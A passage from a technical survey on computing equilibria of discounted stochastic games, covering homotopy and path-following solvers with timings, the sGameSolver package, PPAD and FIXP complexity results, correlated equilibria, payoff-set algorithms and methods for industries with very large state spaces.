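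They also use a change of variables that nearly halves the size of the system. Each action has a probability x and a shortfall ℓ, the amount by which its payoff falls short of the player's value. The product of x and ℓ is w² times a constant, and a single number y determines both. At the end of the path, if y is positive, the player uses the action, with x = y² and ℓ = 0. If y is negative, the player does not use it, and x = 0 and ℓ = y².

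*The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure* (Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023) adds logarithmic terms to linear tracing. The players begin with a smoothed best response to the prior, which the solver finds by value iteration on one MDP per player. Each MDP has a unique solution because the logarithmic terms are strictly concave. As t approaches 1, the probability of an inferior action shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − t, divided by how much worse the action is.

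| Method | Starting strategies | Path | Converges for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear tracing (Herings and Peeters) | Best responses to a prior | Smooth pieces with corners | Generic games |
| Global Newton (Govindan and Wilson) | Equilibrium with large bonuses | Smooth pieces with corners | Generic games |
| Quantal response (Eibelshäuser and Poensgen) | All actions equally likely | Inside the strategy space | All games |
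| Interior-point (Dang and colleagues) | Any fully mixed profile | Smooth and inside | All games |
| Logarithmic tracing (Eibelshäuser and colleagues) | Smoothed best responses to a prior | Smooth and inside | All games |

The special parameters seem to matter more for the proofs than in practice. Dang and colleagues always set their perturbation to zero and still reached a solution. Eibelshäuser and colleagues report that giving all logarithms the same weight caused no trouble. The only singular points they met were simple crossings of two curves, which a solver can step across.

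### Perfect equilibria and game trees

Later work uses the same techniques to select more plausible equilibria. *Computing perfect stationary equilibria in stochastic games* (Li, Dang and Herings, 2024) looks for equilibria that survive when every player occasionally makes mistakes. In its example, two players each have three actions in one state and no choice in the other, where their payoffs are zero. The game has three pure stationary equilibria, in which both players choose their first, second or third action and each receives 0, 1 or 2 respectively whenever play is in the state with a choice. The third gives both players the highest payoff, but only the second survives, because the second action is never worse than the others, whatever the opponent does, and is strictly better than each of them against some mistakes.

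Computing any equilibrium and then testing it is impractical because the test is NP-hard. Li and colleagues instead require every action to be played with at least a small probability. The logarithmic term reaches zero before this minimum does, so the last part of the path consists of equilibria of games in which mistakes become increasingly rare.

*Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) applies a quantal-response path to games on a finite tree, in which players may not know everything that has happened. A complete plan specifies a move for every situation a player could face, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Hou instead works with each player's possible sequences of moves, whose number grows only linearly. This extends path-following to games with hidden information, but only to games that end, not to discounted games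 with an infinite horizon.

### The cost of a step and the number of steps

Each step solves a linear system in all S·n·(A + 1) unknowns. With 100 states and two players with three actions each, elimination takes about 170 million multiplications, and a third player raises this to 576 million. The solver must also compute the derivatives by averaging payoffs and transitions over all joint actions, which takes on the order of n·S²·Aⁿ operations.

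The solver is guaranteed to converge, but how long it will take is hard to predict. Dang and colleagues conclude that one can work out how much computation each iteration takes but not the total number of iterations, since the path depends on the game. They point out that the problem is among the hardest in the class PPAD, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

### Timings for the interior-point path

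Dang and colleagues compared their method with Li and Dang's 2020 version of linear tracing, which accepts any starting point. They set γ = 0.95, ran both methods in MATLAB on a 2.00 GHz Core i7 PC, and stopped when w fell below 10⁻⁶. The table gives averages over ten runs for games with five actions per player and random payoffs between −10 and 10.

| Players | States | Interior-point, seconds (iterations) | Linear tracing, seconds (iterations) |
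|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 122 (3,840) | 715 (9,776) |
| 3 | 3 | 76 (2,566) | 581 (8,309) |
| 4 | 2 | 65 (1,256) | 472 (6,548) |
| 5 | 2 | 85 (574) | 887 (4,369) |

The interior-point path was 3.3 to 13.5 times as fast across all sizes and with up to three quarters of the payoffs set to zero. It needed fewer iterations, and each one took less time. The largest game it solved within 30,000 seconds had five players, five states and eight actions, and took about 7.7 hours even though 95% of its payoffs were zero.

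They also tried PATH, a widely used solver for complementarity problems. It uses a version of Newton's method and is not guaranteed to succeed here. Each row of the table covers ten random games with two states and five actions. The median times include only the games that both programs solved.

| Players | Games PATH solved | PATH, seconds | Interior-point, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
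| 3 | 8 of 10 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 3.7 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 4 of 10 | 15.5 | 55.5 |

The interior-point method solved all 40. In further tests with 100 games per size, PATH's success rate fell as games grew, most steeply with the number of states, while the interior-point method never failed. For a small game, it is therefore reasonable to try PATH first and switch to path-following if PATH fails.

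### Timings for logarithmic tracing

Eibelshäuser and colleagues solved much larger games. The average times below are for random games with payoffs rounded to tenths, which makes exact ties common. Each average under 15 minutes is over 100 games, and each longer one is over ten. A dash marks sizes they did not report.

| States | Actions | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
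| 20 | 8 | 4 s | 47 s | 5 min 53 s | 51 min |
| 50 | 4 | 10 s | 1 min 45 s | 12 min 30 s | 58 min |
| 100 | 2 | 5 s | 29 s | 3 min | 11 min 53 s |
| 200 | 2 | 34 s | 6 min 47 s | 53 min | 6 h 40 min |
| 800 | 2 | 49 min | – | – | – |

Fewer than 1% of runs failed at first with the default tracking settings. Games with ties, which linear tracing is not guaranteed to solve, took only 11% longer on average than similar games without ties.

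In these timings, doubling the number of states from 100 upwards multiplied the time by 7 to 10 for two players with two actions each. Elimination alone would multiply it by 8, so the number of steps seems to grow slowly in these games. With four actions each, going from 100 to 200 states raised the time from about 2 minutes to 51 minutes, a factor of 26, so the paths in those games probably also needed many more steps. In the games with 20 states and eight actions, each extra player multiplied the time by 7 to 12. This is close to the eightfold growth in joint actions and well above the factor of 2 to 3.4 that the linear system would explain.

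Running times can differ greatly between games of the same size. For games with 100 states, four players and two actions, the average was 3 minutes and the standard deviation was 4 minutes 9 seconds. Each step takes about the same time in all these games, so the variation must come mostly from the number of steps needed to follow each path.

For five players, five states and eight actions, logarithmic tracing averaged 53 seconds, while the interior-point method took 7.7 hours. The two groups used different software, payoffs and stopping rules, so most of that gap may be unrelated to the choice of path.

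### Long horizons

Neither set of timings shows the effect of the discount factor, but the equations give some idea of it. The strategies need not move further when γ is close to one. In the two-state game, raising γ from 0.75 to 0.999999 changes p only from 0.667 to 0.500 and q from 0.417 to 0.500.

Every value starts at 1 on Dang and colleagues' path. If play never leaves a state and the payoff there is 1 per round, the state's value must end at 1/(1 − γ), so the path is at least 9 units long for γ = 0.9 and 999 for γ = 0.999. The extra length adds few steps if the solver can keep doubling its step length on straight stretches. If the solver has a maximum step length, the number of steps can grow in proportion to the horizon.

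Much of this movement comes very late. Multiplying future payoffs by 1 − w is equivalent to lowering the discount factor to (1 − w)γ, so the artificial game has a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ + w) rounds. The value of that state is still only half its final size when w has fallen to 0.001 for γ = 0.999, or to 10⁻⁶ for γ = 0.999999. Dang and colleagues stop at w = 10⁻⁶, so a user with γ this close to 1 has to continue to a much smaller w and should recompute the values from the final strategies. Logarithmic tracing keeps the full horizon, but its penalty terms add up over that horizon, so 1 − t must also end up well below 1 − γ.

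A long horizon can also force shorter steps, because the values become more sensitive to the strategies and the predictor becomes less accurate. Solving the game at a moderate discount factor and then following the equilibrium as γ rises can reduce this problem. *A User's Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games Using the Homotopy Method* recommends this kind of path-following, which changes a feature of the game itself along the path, for exploring games with several equilibria. The corners in the two-state game show that such a path may need a small logarithmic term to stay smooth.

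### Using sGameSolver

sGameSolver is a free Python package that implements both the quantal-response path and logarithmic tracing. The user enters the game as a table with one row for each state and joint action, giving the payoffs and the probabilities of the next states. A separate row holds the discount factors, which may differ between players. Solving the game then takes a few lines:

```
game = sgamesolver.SGame.from_table("my_game.xlsx")
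path = sgamesolver.homotopy.QRE(game)
path.solver_setup()
path.solve()
```

Replacing `QRE` with `LogTracing` selects the logarithmic tracing path. The developers find the quantal-response path more robust, while logarithmic tracing can search for several equilibria. In their sample run, a random game with 64 states, two players and four actions took 247 steps and 15 seconds. The program prints the step number, the path variable, the distance travelled and the current step length. The step length grew from 3.4 at step 37 to 1,000 at the end, and the path variable, here the precision λ, reached 11,470.

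Trouble usually shows up in those numbers. If the step length keeps shrinking while the path variable hardly moves, the solver has reached a stretch where the equations are badly conditioned. A falling path variable may just mean a turning point, so it does not by itself indicate a problem. If the path returns to the same points, a step was too long and the solver has jumped to another curve, because the curve from the starting point cannot close on itself.

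sGameSolver's *Interacting with the solver* describes the remedies. The user can switch on a record of the path, plot it to find a loop or a difficult stretch, return to an earlier step and continue from there with different settings. Returning to a point before the jump and allowing only shorter steps is the natural cure for a loop. The program can also save its position to a file, which is useful for runs that take hours, but the file does not contain the game or the settings.

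Even when a run succeeds, its output is worth checking against the one-round equilibrium condition. One of Dang and colleagues' examples is the two-state zero-sum game with payoffs 3 and 1 from the first section. They state γ = 0.95 but print equilibrium probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, which are correct for γ = 0.75. At 0.95 the correct probabilities are 0.64 and 0.36, and the column player could gain about 0.2 against the printed ones. This may be only a misprint, but computing the stage game once reveals it.

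### Finding further equilibria

The simplest way to look for more equilibria is to restart the solver from a different prior or strategy profile. In the stag hunt, a prior under which both players are certain to choose stag leads to the equilibrium in which they do, and likewise for hare. Solving from a grid of priors also shows what share of them leads to each equilibrium.

These shares depend on the method as well as on the game. Stag is the best reply to any prior above 2/3, but with a weight of 1 on the logarithms, the path leads to stag only if the prior is above 11/12. The logarithms pull the starting strategies towards equal probabilities, to which hare is the better reply. With a weight of 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.69. An analyst who wants the starting point to reflect the players' beliefs should therefore use a small weight and check that the result does not depend on its exact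 size.

The stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which both players choose stag with probability 2/3. Only a prior exactly at the threshold leads there. Almost all games have an odd number of equilibria. For a given prior, one lies on the path from the starting point, and separate curves typically connect the others in pairs. If the equilibrium paired with the third one is already known, the solver can reach the third more reliably by following the curve between them.

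To do this, the user sets up the path for the stag prior but starts the solver at the hare equilibrium and reverses its direction. With a logarithmic weight of 1, t falls from 1 to about 0.636, where the probability of stag is 0.35. The path turns there and climbs back to t = 1 at the mixed equilibrium. The program normally stops when t is 1, so it would stop immediately at this starting point. The user therefore sets the target to 0.99 first and changes it back to 1 for the final stretch.

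Neither kind of restart can show that the list is complete, because some equilibria may be connected only to one another. Finding every equilibrium requires following many paths for the full set of polynomial equations. Judd and Schmedders note in *Finding All Solutions to Dynamic Stochastic Games* that these systems often have more than a million equations. But if play never returns to a state it has left, one can solve the states in reverse order, which reduces the problem to a sequence of systems with 100 to 1,000 equations each. Games in which firms can regain lost market share cannot be split up this way.

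## How difficulty grows with the players, and easier solution concepts

Path-following solvers reach an equilibrium of any finite discounted game, but nobody has a useful bound on how many steps they need. Better algorithms probably won't remove this problem easily, because computing a stationary equilibrium of a general-sum game is at least as hard as every problem in the class PPAD, even with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring strategies that depend only on the current state, and some other kinds of equilibrium are far easier to compute.

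### Searching for the end of a path

PPAD is defined by one search problem on a directed graph. Every vertex has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated points. Given a vertex with an outgoing edge but no incoming one, the task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends. One must exist because the path from the given vertex has to end somewhere.

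The graph is too large to write down. In the definition that Deng and colleagues use, the vertices are all strings of n binary digits, and two small circuits compute the next and the previous vertex. Following the path from the known vertex always leads to a solution, but it can take almost 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

PPAD contains the search problems that a program can translate into this one in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it in this way, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists.

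Any end of any path solves the task. Deng and colleagues note that finding the end of the path that starts at the known vertex is PSPACE-complete, which is probably much harder. A solver that follows a single path may therefore do more work than the problem requires.

Computing an equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, one could turn any logical formula into a game whose equilibria show whether the formula has a solution. If the formula had no solution, an equilibrium of its game would be a short, checkable proof of that, but most researchers doubt that such proofs always exist. This argument relies on the guarantee that every game has an equilibrium. Questions without such a guarantee can be harder. For example, deciding whether a stochastic game has a pure equilibrium is PSPACE-hard.

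### Approximate equilibria are in PPAD

Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is in PPAD, and *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proved it independently. Deng and colleagues use the Nash-style formula from the first section, which leaves a profile unchanged exactly when it is an equilibrium. They show that a profile is an ε-equilibrium if the formula moves it by no more than ε² times a factor that depends polynomially on the game. Path-end search on a fine grid over the strategy space finds such a profile.

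The grid must be finer the more the formula's output can change when its input changes slightly. With payoffs of at most R, the bound on this sensitivity is 9nS²A²R/(1 − γ)². For two players, 100 states, three actions and R = 1, it is 162 million at γ = 0.9. Each extra nine in γ multiplies the bound by 100, which adds only about seven binary digits to each coordinate of a vertex's label. The problem therefore stays in PPAD however close γ is to one, but every added digit doubles the number of vertices.

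When players move simultaneously, computing an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The PPAD-hardness carries over from one-shot games. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the game's tables, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

### How states can replace players

A turn-based game with one state is trivial, because the only player with a choice takes the best action. Turn-based games also have small tables, even with many players. Yet Jin and colleagues proved that computing a stationary equilibrium in them is PPAD-hard, and Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in 2022 that this is true even with two players. Hansen and Nie (2025) state in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that both results hold at γ = 1/2 and for some small constant error ε.

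These proofs translate a circuit into a game whose equilibria reveal consistent values for all the gates. A NOT gate, which outputs 1 for input 0 and 0 for input 1, shows the idea. Give each gate its own state and its own player, and set γ = 1/2. In that state the player can either

- stop, which pays the player 1/4 and ends the game, or
- test, which pays nothing now and moves to the state of the gate that supplies the input.

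The probability that a gate's player stops represents the gate's output. A player who tests an input gate receives 1 if the input gate's player stops. If that player stops with probability x, testing is worth about x/2, so the player deciding whether to test prefers to stop when x is below 1/2 and to test when x is above 1/2, as a NOT gate requires.

When three such gates are connected in a ring, no assignment of zeros and ones is consistent, because the values would have to alternate around an odd number of gates. The corresponding game has an equilibrium in which every player stops with probability 0.483. This probability is not exactly 1/2 because play can go around the ring and return to the player who first tested. A full reduction also needs other kinds of gates, and payoffs that keep such side effects small.

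With one player per gate, the number of players grows with the circuit. Jin and colleagues' result holds even if each player controls one state and receives nonzero payoffs in at most four states. But one player can control many gates if the incentives at those gates do not interfere. Daskalakis and co-authors observed that five players are enough when each gate feeds at most two others, and they reduced the number to two with an intricate colouring of the gates.

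Hansen and Nie gave a simpler proof of hardness by reducing from the problem in *Pure-Circuit* (2022), where each node is 0, 1 or something in between. This problem remains PPAD-hard when the nodes form two groups and each node interacts only with nodes in the other group, so one player can control each group. Hansen and Nie also show that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any ε below about 0.0006, when payoffs are between 0 and 1 and averaged with the discount weights.

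One-shot games, by contrast, are easier to solve when there are only two players. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions in about N^(log N) steps for any constant ε. A comparable algorithm for stationary equilibria of two-player stochastic games would solve every problem in PPAD in quasipolynomial time. A stochastic game with many states can therefore be hard even with two players, whereas a one-shot game at constant error can be this hard only with many players.

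Restricting the payoffs can remove the difficulty. Jin and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based games in which each player receives payoffs only at a single state they control, and those payoffs all have the same sign. These games always have a pure stationary equilibrium, and the algorithm finds one through repeated approximate best responses. The NOT gate violates the condition because a player's payoff for testing depends on what someone else does in another state.

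### A moderate discount factor does not help

For turn-based zero-sum games, fixing γ gives a strongly polynomial algorithm, and the guarantee is very good at γ = 1/2. Fixing γ gives no similar guarantee for general-sum games, because the hardness proofs already apply at γ = 1/2, where the effective horizon is two rounds.

The short horizon does help if strategies may depend on the round number. The rounds after the eleventh carry less than 0.0005 of the total weight, so with payoffs between 0 and 1, backward induction over 11 rounds gives an equilibrium within that error from the start of play. Halving the allowed error adds one round. In a turn-based game, backward induction only requires picking the mover's best action in each state at each step. A stationary equilibrium is harder to find because the same strategy has to be optimal in every round, so a change in one state can affect the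 incentives in all the others and, through them, in that state itself.

These are worst-case results, so they are consistent with the success of path-following on games with hundreds of states and do not predict how long a particular game will take.

### Exact equilibria with two, three and four players

When exact equilibria may be irrational, PPAD covers the problem of finding approximate ones. The corresponding class for exact equilibria is FIXP, which contains the problems of finding a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maxima and minima. Limiting multiplication to fixed constants rules out products of unknowns, like the one behind the √13 in the first section, and turns FIXP into PPAD.

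Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2021) proved in *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* that computing an exact stationary equilibrium of a discounted n-player game is FIXP-complete. They also explain that, for ordinary computers, FIXP covers finding a point close to an exact equilibrium, whereas PPAD covers finding a point where no player can gain much by changing strategy. For example, if two actions differ in value by 0.001, always choosing the worse one may be a 0.001-equilibrium, but it is as far as possible from an exact equilibrium that never uses that action.

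The number of players matters more in turn-based games. Hansen and Nie proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is still in PPAD, so the problem is PPAD-complete. Such a game has a rational stationary equilibrium if its data are rational, and Lemke's algorithm can find it in principle.

The two-state game with "keep" and "send" shows why. In equilibrium, state 2 is worth 16/3 to player 1. Player 1 gets 7 there if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends. Any value between 3 and 7 is possible, so the algorithm can look for consistent values first, without multiplying a probability by a value, and work out the mix afterwards. Here player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

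With three players, each mix must produce the right values for two other players at once. If the mover uses two actions, this pair of values must lie on the line between two unknown points, and that condition contains products of unknowns. Hansen and Nie construct three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational. They use these games to prove that four-player games are at least as hard as SQRTSUM, the problem of comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. The table summarises what is known about exact stationary equilibria.

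| Players | Taking turns | Moving simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | PPAD-complete | In FIXP and SQRTSUM-hard |
| 3 | Sometimes only irrational | FIXP-complete |
| 4 or more | SQRTSUM-hard | FIXP-complete |

For most applications this distinction matters little, since an equilibrium accurate to six digits is good enough.

### What changed in October 2026

Some hardness results for approximate equilibria depended on an unproved conjecture. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that circuit problems stay PPAD-hard even if a solution may violate a small constant fraction of the gates. They called this a PCP for PPAD, after the theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs, which gives an analogous result for NP. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states a precise version of the conjecture,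 in which each node feeds at most two gate inputs and each gate may also be slightly inaccurate.

The fraction of gates that may fail cannot be large, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if it exceeds a fifth. With no failures allowed, the problem is PPAD-complete for any constant inaccuracy below 1/6 and easy from 1/6 upwards.

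The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD. If its constants match the conjecture's, results that assumed the conjecture now hold unconditionally. Reductions of the kind that Hansen and Nie use could then rely on the theorem too, because *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that the conjecture has an equivalent form for Pure-Circuit. The theorem was not needed to prove that stationary Nash equilibria are hard to compute when the error bound applies from every starting state.

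Later that month, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three literals per clause can be satisfied, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)), ignoring polynomial factors. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments.

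None of the PPAD, FIXP or SQRTSUM results above used ETH, because they compare problems with one another instead of assuming a running time. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) uses a related assumption, "ETH for PPAD", under which path-end search takes nearly exponential time. Given this assumption, it proves a lower bound showing that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm is essentially optimal for one-shot games.

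The new algorithm affects this assumption only slightly. A path-end problem whose circuits have n gates can be written as a 3-SAT formula with O(n) variables, so path-end search no longer needs 2^(cn) steps. But the algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of less than √(log n), and the o(1) term in Rubinstein's bound, N^(log^(1−o(1)) N), already allows for a factor that small.

Another lower bound did rest on ETH itself. It concerns finding an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff in a two-player one-shot game, the kind that some selection rules select. A polynomial-time algorithm for this task would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√n steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The new algorithm is much slower than that, so the task still looks hard.

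This has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

### Correlated equilibria that change from round to round

In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a joint action at random and privately tells each player their part, and no player gains by disobeying. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement because each player decides whether to follow the referee before hearing the recommendation.

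In the one-shot game from two sections ago, the players receive 3 and 1 if both choose A, 1 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If a referee flips a coin to decide whether both play A or both play B, each player receives 2 on average, compared with 0.75 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

Linear programming finds these equilibria. The program for a coarse correlated equilibrium has one unknown probability for each joint action and one constraint for each action of each player, so a game with three players and three actions each has 27 unknowns and nine constraints. For a stochastic game, backward induction solves one such program per state and round. The referee's recommendations then depend on the state and the round number, so the result is a non-stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium.

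The number of stage games is the same as in backward induction for a Nash equilibrium, but each can now be solved in polynomial time. The programs still grow quickly with the number of players, and ten players with three actions each need 59,049 unknowns per program. An alternative is the decentralised learning algorithm that Daskalakis and co-authors published in 2023. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the algorithm's running time and the number of rounds of play it needs as polynomial in all parameters.

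Allowing correlation helps little if the strategies must be stationary. In a turn-based game, only one player moves in each state, so there are no simultaneous moves to correlate. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in such a game is therefore a stationary Nash equilibrium, and finding one is PPAD-hard, as Jin and colleagues point out.

A "perfect" approximate equilibrium limits how much a player can gain by deviating from every starting state, and finding one is PPAD-hard for a constant error without further assumptions. The plain version limits only the average gain over starting states, so a solution can be badly wrong in a few of them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists the plain version's hardness for constant error as conditional on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, so OpenAI's theorem would matter for this version.

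The next table compares the targets for approximate equilibria. The polynomial entries assume that the horizon is not exponentially long.

| Target | Stationary | Depends on the round |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, turn-based | PPAD-complete | Polynomial |
| Nash, simultaneous moves | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Coarse correlated, simultaneous moves | PPAD-hard | Polynomial |

The last option therefore suits users who can accept a referee and strategies that change over time, such as a planner who coordinates robots or network traffic. It is less suitable for an economist who studies firms that have no common signal.

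### Computing every achievable payoff

Some algorithms look for the set of all equilibrium payoffs instead of a single equilibrium. They need no rule for selecting an equilibrium, so they avoid the jumps that make value iteration fail in general-sum games. However, they must keep a set of payoff combinations for each state, whereas a zero-sum game needs only one number per state.

*Solving Stochastic Games* (Dermed and Isbell, 2009) approximates this set to within a relative error of ε in time polynomial in 1/ε. The method extends a Bellman equation for sets from Murray and Gordon, and in tests it took orders of magnitude less computation than the theory predicts. The number of players still matters because the set has one dimension per player. Approximating a smooth convex set in n dimensions to within ε can take on the order of (1/ε)^((n−1)/2) corners. At ε = 0.01, that is about 10 corners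 for two players, 100 for three and 10,000 for five.

Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov's 2020 algorithm computes the payoffs of all pure subgame-perfect equilibria, which are strategy profiles that remain equilibria after every history. It assumes that all players see every action and a public random draw in each round. The draw lets them switch between equilibria at random, which makes each state's payoff set convex. With two players, the algorithm can store each set as a polygon.

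The standard update for such sets starts with a polygon for each state that is certain to contain every equilibrium payoff:

1. Find each player's lowest payoff in each polygon. This is the punishment for deviating.
2. For each joint action, work out how much each player must expect from the future to prefer that action to the best deviation followed by punishment.
3. Add today's payoffs to every discounted average of points from the next states' polygons that meets these requirements.
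4. Make the new polygon the smallest convex set that contains the results for all joint actions.

The polygons shrink towards the true sets, but often only by the factor γ per update, as in value iteration. Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov speed this up at corners that no requirement from step 2 limits. There, they use the new corners themselves as the future payoffs and solve a linear system, as in policy iteration. For the other corners, they take the future payoff from the old polygon.

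The two-state "keep" and "send" game illustrates the speedup. At γ = 3/4 no player can get more than 12, so the algorithm can start with a square from 0 to 12 in each state. At the corner with the highest total payoff, the standard update lowers the total for state 2 from 24 to 22, then to 20.5, and its error after n updates is 8 × 0.75ⁿ. The faster method finds that player 1 should send and player 2 should keep, checks that neither requirement binds, and solves for the exact total of 16 immediately. At γ = 0.99, the standard update needs 528 updates to bring the same error below 1.

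Working out the final sets by hand gives a triangle for each state:

| State | Corners (payoffs to players 1 and 2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0), (4, 6.48), (9, 6) |
| 2 | (3, 4), (3, 4.86), (12, 4) |

From state 1, the players can get 9 and 6 if player 1 sends and player 2 keeps forever, compared with 4 and 5.33 in the stationary equilibrium. If player 2 ever sends play back, player 1 keeps from then on and player 2 gets nothing more. Player 1 is willing to keep because keeping gives player 1 a payoff of 4, while sending again would lead to a punishment worth only 2.25. Stationary strategies cannot include such threats because they ignore how play reached the current state.

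In preliminary simulations, Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov found their method significantly more efficient than existing ones. They also derived bounds on the computation needed for two-player games, but these do not carry over to games with more players. With two players, each requirement binds along a straight line, which crosses the boundary of a convex polygon at most twice, so a joint action can create at most four corners where a requirement binds. With three players, a requirement binds along a plane, which can cut the payoff set along a polygon with any number of sides. Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov give an example with more than two players in which the exact payoff set has infinitely many corners, so a program can only approximate it.

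## Games with too many states to enumerate

Almost every algorithm described so far stores values and strategies for every state and updates all of them repeatedly. This works for thousands of states, but in many applications the number of states is exponential in the number of players. Each player has their own state, such as a firm's product quality or a robot's position, and the state of the game is the list of these individual states.

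### Counting the states of an industry

A standard example is the quality ladder, an industry model that Pakes and McGuire used in their 1994 work on iterating best responses. Each firm's product has a quality level. In every period, each firm earns a profit that depends on all firms' quality levels and decides how much to invest. Investment may raise the product's quality by one level, and depreciation may lower it by one.

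With N firms and M levels there are Mᴺ states, so five firms with 18 levels have 18⁵ = 1,889,568 states. If the firms are interchangeable, the program only needs to store the number of firms at each level. Each such distribution corresponds to one arrangement of five stars, which represent the firms, and 17 bars, which separate the 18 levels. There are 22!/(5!·17!) = 26,334 arrangements, and the general formula is (N + M − 1)!/(N!(M − 1)!).

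*Avoiding the curse of dimensionality in dynamic stochastic games* (Doraszelski and Judd, 2012) describes how programs use this reduction by storing only the states whose levels are in ascending order. If firms 1, 2 and 3 are at levels 2, 1 and 3, the program finds firm 1's value as the second entry for the state (1, 2, 3).

| Firms | All states | States if firms are interchangeable | Possible next states |
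|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 324 | 171 | 9 |
| 5 | 1,889,568 | 26,334 | 243 |
| 8 | 11 billion | 1,081,575 | 6,561 |
| 10 | 3.6 trillion | 8,436,285 | 59,049 |

The reduction assumes that profits and transition probabilities do not depend on which firm is which. It also assumes that all firms use the same strategy, which depends on how many rivals are at each level but not on who they are. It therefore excludes equilibria in which identical firms behave differently. For example, if two identical firms can enter a market with room for only one, it may be an equilibrium for firm 1 to enter and firm 2 to stay out, but a program that imposes symmetry cannot find it.

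Even the reduced count grows quickly if each firm has several characteristics. With two characteristics at 18 levels each, a firm can be in 324 positions, and five interchangeable firms have about 31 billion states. Expected values are a separate problem. Each firm can move up, move down or stay, so computing one expected value means summing over 3ᴺ next states (last column of the table), and symmetry does little to shorten this sum.

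Some games have infinitely many states because a quantity such as a firm's capacity varies continuously. Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *Existence of ε-Nash Equilibria in Nonzero-Sum Borel Stochastic Games*, prove that under certain continuity conditions, if the states are approximated by a fine enough grid, an equilibrium of the resulting finite game is an ε-equilibrium of the original. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities, so a grid for many firms can also have too many states to enumerate.

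### Updating only the states that play visits

Firms in equilibrium may never reach most of the possible states. A large market, for example, rarely has only one active firm. Pakes and McGuire (2001), in *Stochastic Algorithms, Symmetric Markov Perfect Equilibrium, and the 'Curse' of Dimensionality*, use this in an algorithm that simulates the industry and updates one state at a time. For each firm in each visited state, it stores an estimate of the firm's future value if its investment succeeds and another if it fails. Each iteration has four steps:

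1. Find each firm's best investment in the current state, given the stored estimates.
2. Draw the success or failure of every firm's investment, and any shock to the whole industry.
3. Evaluate the resulting state with the current estimates, and average this value into the estimates for the state where the firms invested.
4. Move to the new state and repeat.

The algorithm averages random draws instead of summing over all next states, so the work per iteration grows only in proportion to the number of active firms. For example, if the average of 99 draws is 12, a new draw of 14 changes it to 12.02. But the estimates contain random error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits to a state, so the algorithm needs many more iterations.

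If the estimates converge, the simulation eventually enters a recurrent set, a group of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. In Pakes and McGuire's tests, doubling the size of the market raised the average number of active firms from 3.4 to 6.6 and the number of visited states from 21,300 to 117,500. The number of visited states grew more slowly in the largest markets, because states with few firms dropped out as states with many firms entered.

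With at most six firms, the algorithm needed 3.3% of the memory and about half the computing time of a method that sweeps through all the states. With at most ten, it needed about 0.4% of the memory and a projected 0.4% of the time. It was also accurate for the six-firm model, where the average value of a firm was 12.40, compared with 12.39 from the full method, and the correlation between the two sets of values was 0.9998.

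Checking for convergence takes much of the remaining time. After every million iterations of the final run, the program compares its averages with exact sums over next states, and the time needed to compute these sums grows exponentially with the number of firms. In the largest market, a million iterations took 11 minutes and each check took two hours. The whole run took about two hours of updates and six hours of checks on a workstation of the time.

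The check weights states by how often play visits them, so values in rarely visited states can be poor. Outside the recurrent set, three problems remain:

- **Deviations.** A firm could leave the recurrent set by investing differently, so ruling out a profitable deviation requires values for states that play never reaches. Pakes and McGuire prove that overestimates are sufficient, because an action that looks unattractive even with an overestimated future cannot be worthwhile. In their later runs, however, they simply gave such states zero probability in the check, after finding that the choice hardly affected the results.
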